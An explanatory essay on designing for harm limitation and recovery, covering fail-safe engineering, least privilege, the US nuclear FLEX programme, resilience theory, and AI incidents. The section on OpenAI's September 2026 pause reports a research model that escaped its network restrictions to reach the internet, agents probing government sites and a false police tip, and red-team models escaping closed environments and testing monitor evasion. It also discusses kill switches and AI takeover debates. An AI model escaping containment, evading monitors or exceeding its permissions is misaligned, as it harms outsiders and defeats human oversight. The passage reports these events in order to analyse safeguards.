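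## Limiting harm and recovering from it whatever the cause

A fire door holds back a fire whether it began with a cigarette, a faulty plug or an arsonist. Designers can similarly prepare for threats that no reviewer has named by limiting how much damage a failure can do and making recovery easier. These measures still rest on assumptions, but mostly about the system itself, such as whether it can stop safely, and designers can often check those in advance.

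### Measures that work without a named threat

A safety margin is the simplest of these measures. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 40 tonnes may design it for 80, and the extra strength helps whether the surprise is a heavier lorry, weaker steel or a mistake in the calculations. The planter of the risk-averse forest gained a similar margin by accepting a slightly smaller harvest. But a margin helps only if the threat acts on the part that has it. A bridge with twice the necessary strength will still fall if the river washes away the soil under its piers. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, warned in a set of slides that adding margin to existing designs "may fall short or be misdirected" as preparation for the unknown (NEI, 2013).

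Passive shutdown needs neither power nor a decision. In George Westinghouse's train air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in if the current fails. Both designs assume that stopping is safe. A train that stops in a burning tunnel is in more danger than one that keeps going, and an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. The running reactors at Fukushima shut down, but their fuel kept producing enough heat to melt without cooling.

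*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes denying access by default among its principles for designing secure systems. Suppose a clerk needs 12 of a company's 400 files. An administrator who lists the forbidden files has to think of 388, and forgetting one leaves that file open to the clerk, perhaps for years. If the administrator instead lists the 12 permitted files and forgets one, the clerk will report the problem the same day. Mistakes in a list of permitted files therefore tend to be found before they do harm.

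Another of their principles is least privilege, giving each user and program only the access the job requires. This limits the damage whether the cause is a thief, a careless user or a faulty program. For example, a model with permission only to read web pages could not have sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

Both principles assume that the permitted actions are harmless, even in combination. A clerk who is allowed to read the customer list and send email can leak the list. Permissions also tend to grow, because people complain when they are denied access but rarely complain about having access they don't need.

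Compartments limit how far damage spreads. Suppose a company divides 100 computers into ten groups of 10. An intruder who breaks into one computer and spreads freely within its group reaches 10 computers instead of 100. If the intruder also has a 10 per cent chance of getting into each of the other groups, the average rises to 19. But if one stolen password opens every group, the intruder reaches all 100. The *Titanic* could stay afloat with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four, and the walls between them were too low to stop water from spilling over.

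People can also limit harm if they have the authority to stop a process before anyone knows what is wrong. Workers at Toyota's car factories, for example, can pull a cord to halt the production line. This helps only if someone notices the trouble in time, the stop mechanism works, and people are willing to use it. Workers reprimanded for stopping the line needlessly will probably not pull the cord again.

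### Portable pumps for American nuclear plants

After Fukushima, the American nuclear industry bought emergency equipment based on the functions the equipment would have to restore. The industry called the programme FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping capability".

After September 2001, nuclear companies planning for terrorist attacks could not predict which equipment a crashing airliner would destroy. NEI's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response* explains that they instead worked out what they would need to cool the reactor and the used fuel pool if the installed systems failed. They bought portable pumps, generators and battery packs and stored them away from the plant. In 2012, an NEI director told Nuclear Engineering International that Fukushima had a different cause but the same effect, so the industry expanded this approach.

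FLEX planners assume that a plant has lost its alternating-current power and its normal means of removing heat, whatever the reason. The plant then responds in three stages:

1. Installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam, keeps the fuel cool for the first few hours.
2. Staff connect portable pumps and generators that the plant keeps on site.
3. A national centre in Memphis or Phoenix sends more equipment within 24 hours, by air if the roads are blocked.

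Each site keeps several sets of equipment and has standard connection points, including alternatives in different parts of the plant in case one is damaged.

The cost of FLEX is hard to determine. NEI puts the cost of all the industry's work after Fukushima at more than $4 billion, but this includes new vents, instruments, and studies of floods and earthquakes. In 2012 an NEI official estimated that FLEX would cost a couple of million dollars per station, or roughly $130 million for the 65 or so stations then operating. Either FLEX cost much more than that or most of the $4 billion was spent on other work.

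#### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of more than 100 miles per hour damaged all six outside power lines at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Two emergency generators ran until staff reconnected the plant to the grid about 25 hours later. About ten hours after the storm, debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the generators, and operators had to bypass the strainer.

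According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), staff considered moving the FLEX equipment into position but decided not to. The storm slightly damaged the building that housed it, but the equipment remained usable. The event showed that the equipment could survive a severe storm, though it did not test whether staff could connect it in time.

The NRC calculated how likely the storm was to have led to core damage. Its analysts also changed some of their assumptions, as slides by the NRC show:

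| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, with FLEX | 8 in 10,000 |
| Portable equipment fails ten times as often as installed equipment, instead of three times | 12 in 10,000 |
| Staff using FLEX make mistakes five times as often | 19 in 10,000 |
| No FLEX | 78 in 10,000 |

FLEX reduced the calculated risk about tenfold, and fourfold even when staff were assumed to be more error-prone. Human mistakes made more difference than unreliable equipment, so regular practice may be more worthwhile than sturdier generators. But these figures depend on limited experience. Early industry data suggested that portable diesel generators fail to start three to ten times as often as installed ones, and NEI's *EB 16-17* acknowledged that the industry had little history with such equipment.

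#### What critics say about FLEX

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Preventing an American Fukushima* (2016) argues that the accident FLEX prepares for is milder than the one at Fukushima. Plants are allowed to assume that their batteries and electrical distribution equipment will survive, although flooding destroyed much of this equipment at Fukushima. Although the programme is not tied to a particular cause of power failure, its assumptions about what will still work afterwards bring back part of the old threat model.

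The time allowed for connecting the portable equipment may also be too short. An NRC task force recommended that installed equipment last eight hours without outside help. The plan for Three Mile Island allowed only four hours, and the plan for the Perry plant in Ohio allowed six. At Fukushima, workers needed more than 17 hours to start pumping water continuously into Unit 1. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted installed equipment to last 24 hours.

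Another criticism is that plants can store the equipment below the expected flood level. NRC-approved industry guidance allows this if they have a plan and enough time to move it. The task force had suggested storing it five or six metres above that level. NEI says every site later had to show it could still use FLEX during a severe flood. That partly answers the objection about storage, but not the one about batteries.

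The Union of Concerned Scientists also objects that the NRC used FLEX to justify rejecting other improvements, such as moving used fuel out of crowded pools. If the NRC expects FLEX to make every severe accident less likely, each further measure appears to prevent less harm. If it overestimates this effect, it will undervalue all of those measures.

The industry cites Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant hit by the same tsunami, as a success. According to NEI Nuclear Notes (2016), the FLEX strategy, in effect, prevented core damage there. Workers saved the reactors with improvised cables and replacement parts, but one outside power line had survived, so Daini is better evidence for flexible repairs than for coping with a complete blackout.

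### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument for this kind of preparation in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation. Money spent preventing a danger that never arrives can't be spent on one that does, whereas wealth, knowledge and good communications help in almost any emergency.

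Suppose a city expects one disaster a year on average, from a list of 20 possible kinds, and each disaster costs 100. For the same price, it can either prevent four kinds completely or pay for an emergency service that halves the damage from any kind.

| How likely the disasters are | Yearly loss avoided by preventing the four likeliest | Yearly loss avoided by the emergency service |
|---|---|---|
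| All 20 equally likely (5% each) | 20 | 50 |
| One at 62%, the others at 2% each | 68 | 50 |

Prevention is better than an emergency service when a city knows which disaster to expect. Wildavsky accepted this and favoured anticipation for dangers that people could predict and knew how to prevent. An emergency service is better when the city does not know what to expect, because it can also help with unforeseen disasters, provided they do not destroy the service itself.

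Resilience requires people to learn by trial and error, so they have to notice their errors and survive them. People in a city can learn from a small flood how to handle a larger one, but nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

David Woods, an American researcher on safety in complex systems, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to extend what it can handle when a surprise exceeds what was planned for. A brittle system copes well up to its limit and then suddenly collapses. Woods argues that every team or organisation has a limited capacity to adapt, so each will sometimes need help from its neighbours.

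Suppose a hospital ward gains one more patient an hour than it discharges, and extra staff take three hours to arrive. If the manager calls them when three beds are still free, they will arrive just as the ward fills. The manager doesn't need to know whether the patients have flu or were in a train crash. Waiting until the ward is full would leave it short of staff for three hours. But a manager who has filled every bed to cut costs has no spare beds for patients who arrive before the extra staff do.

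Others may also need the same help at the same time. The company that runs the FLEX centres planned to lease helicopters or ask the government for them rather than buy its own. After a large earthquake, hospitals and rescue teams would be asking for helicopters too.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has dealt with several surprises by stopping work, making changes and starting again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model after staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. It used the failures to design new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is trial and error much as Wildavsky recommended, but the errors do not always stay inside the company, as with the attack on Hugging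 Face that came to light the same month.

In August, OpenAI reduced standing access rights and isolated untrusted code more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also required staff to pause an activity after a serious security alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This applies denial by default to alerts, since work stops if any doubt remains. The monitoring behind the rule adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

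On 20 September, a research model found a gap in its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but a monitor did raise an alert, which a person acknowledged.

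Detection worked, but the automatic stop that should have followed failed. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff were confused about whether they should stop the run, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, they should probably have done so within about half an hour.

OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which dates the pause from the incident itself. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) indicates that the company decided on the wider pause only around 25 September. Other advanced work may therefore have continued for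 several days after the gap was discovered.

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, although its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

#### The rules that followed

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It says it cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models continually test the barriers. During the pause, these teams found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from closed environments. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses, and that the teams found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

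Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told the two evaluators it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

OpenAI also built a central halt system called Control Room. Each research job has its own identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a staff member or a monitor orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses its further requests, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. This works even if the job's own program does not respond to the order. Raj explains that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the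 models because researchers' own programs are too varied and change too often.

The 35-second delay exists because the system temporarily stores the results of earlier checks to handle so many requests. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended checking every request and being sceptical of proposals to save time by storing earlier results. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff had another 30 minutes to judge it. If both steps took the full time, the switch's 35-second delay would add only about 1 per cent to that hour. Faster detection and decisions would therefore reduce the harm far more than a faster switch. Control Room also cannot take back anything a model has already sent elsewhere.

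If Control Room itself breaks down, it denies every request. This default is safer for OpenAI, which can tolerate losing some research time, than for a hospital whose AI agents order medicine.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

People outside an AI company can limit the damage from an incident only if they know about it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell the authorities about the most serious incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027.

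If a fault harmed one new organisation every day, a report filed at New York's deadline would come after it had harmed 3 more organisations, and a report filed at California's ordinary deadline would come after 15 more. But an early report is more likely to be incomplete or wrong, and writing it may take time from the people needed to fix the fault. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would avoid much of both problems.

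Both deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not count as a serious incident under either law, but it illustrates the effect of this rule. Anthropic took 72 days to find it, so a report would have been due 75 days after the event under a 72-hour deadline and 87 days after it under a 15-day deadline. Better detection could have saved more than the 12 days between those two dates.

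The laws also define which incidents developers must report. California's definition has four categories, so a developer may not have to report a new kind of failure that fits none of them. Regulators could invite voluntary reports of anything unexpected and give some legal protection to developers that send them.

### Whether people could recover from an AI catastrophe

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. They treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology comparable to electricity, and doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough in advance to rely on prevention. They also reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models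 for estimating that probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor particularly oppose relying on policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. If many products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all. A society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will also be poorly prepared if someone steals a model or learns to build one. They would instead strengthen defences where an attack would do its damage, for instance by restricting access to the materials for biological weapons and helping software developers find flaws before attackers do.

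Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that learning from failures does not work for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Developers can study and correct weaker systems because people can still respond when those systems fail. But no earlier test could fully reproduce the conditions in which a system is first able to overpower humanity, and people might not get a second attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch. They therefore want an international halt to developing such systems.

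The two sides differ on several premises:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI escape human control by greatly exceeding human abilities? | They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people to stay in control | Yes, and developers using current methods would probably lose control |
| How quickly would the effects arrive? | Over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly | Possibly too quickly for people to respond |
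| When does the danger arise? | Mainly when people put AI to use | It could also arise while a developer is still building the system |
| Would lessons from weaker systems carry over? | Mostly, as people adapt step by step | Not reliably, because a stronger system has options that weaker ones lacked |
| What would remain after a serious failure? | Institutions able to repair the damage | Perhaps nobody |

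At OpenAI, a research model reached the internet during training, and agents harmed outsiders before the company had released the models involved. These incidents count against treating deployment as the main source of danger, although the known damage was limited.

The incidents are weak evidence on the last question. OpenAI noticed the September failure, stopped the run and improved its safeguards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to recover from the failures of systems too weak to overpower them. Both views predict the same result, so a long series of successful recoveries does little to show which is right. It would be more informative to see whether safeguards built after one incident still work on the next, more capable model.

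Suppose AI causes 50 serious failures. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unrecoverable, society has a 99.5 per cent chance of recovering from all of them. If the chance is 1 in 100, this falls to about 61 per cent. Nobody has good data for estimating the chance that a failure is unrecoverable. Yudkowsky and Soares would argue that it rises as AI becomes more capable, so the average over past failures could be badly misleading.

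Some policies make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks as measures that should help whatever AI becomes. These measures are also compatible with a halt, though Yudkowsky and Soares consider them far from sufficient.

The sides disagree most over whether to make powerful AI widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor think that competition and openly released models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but acknowledge that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course will be difficult with openly released models, because a government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
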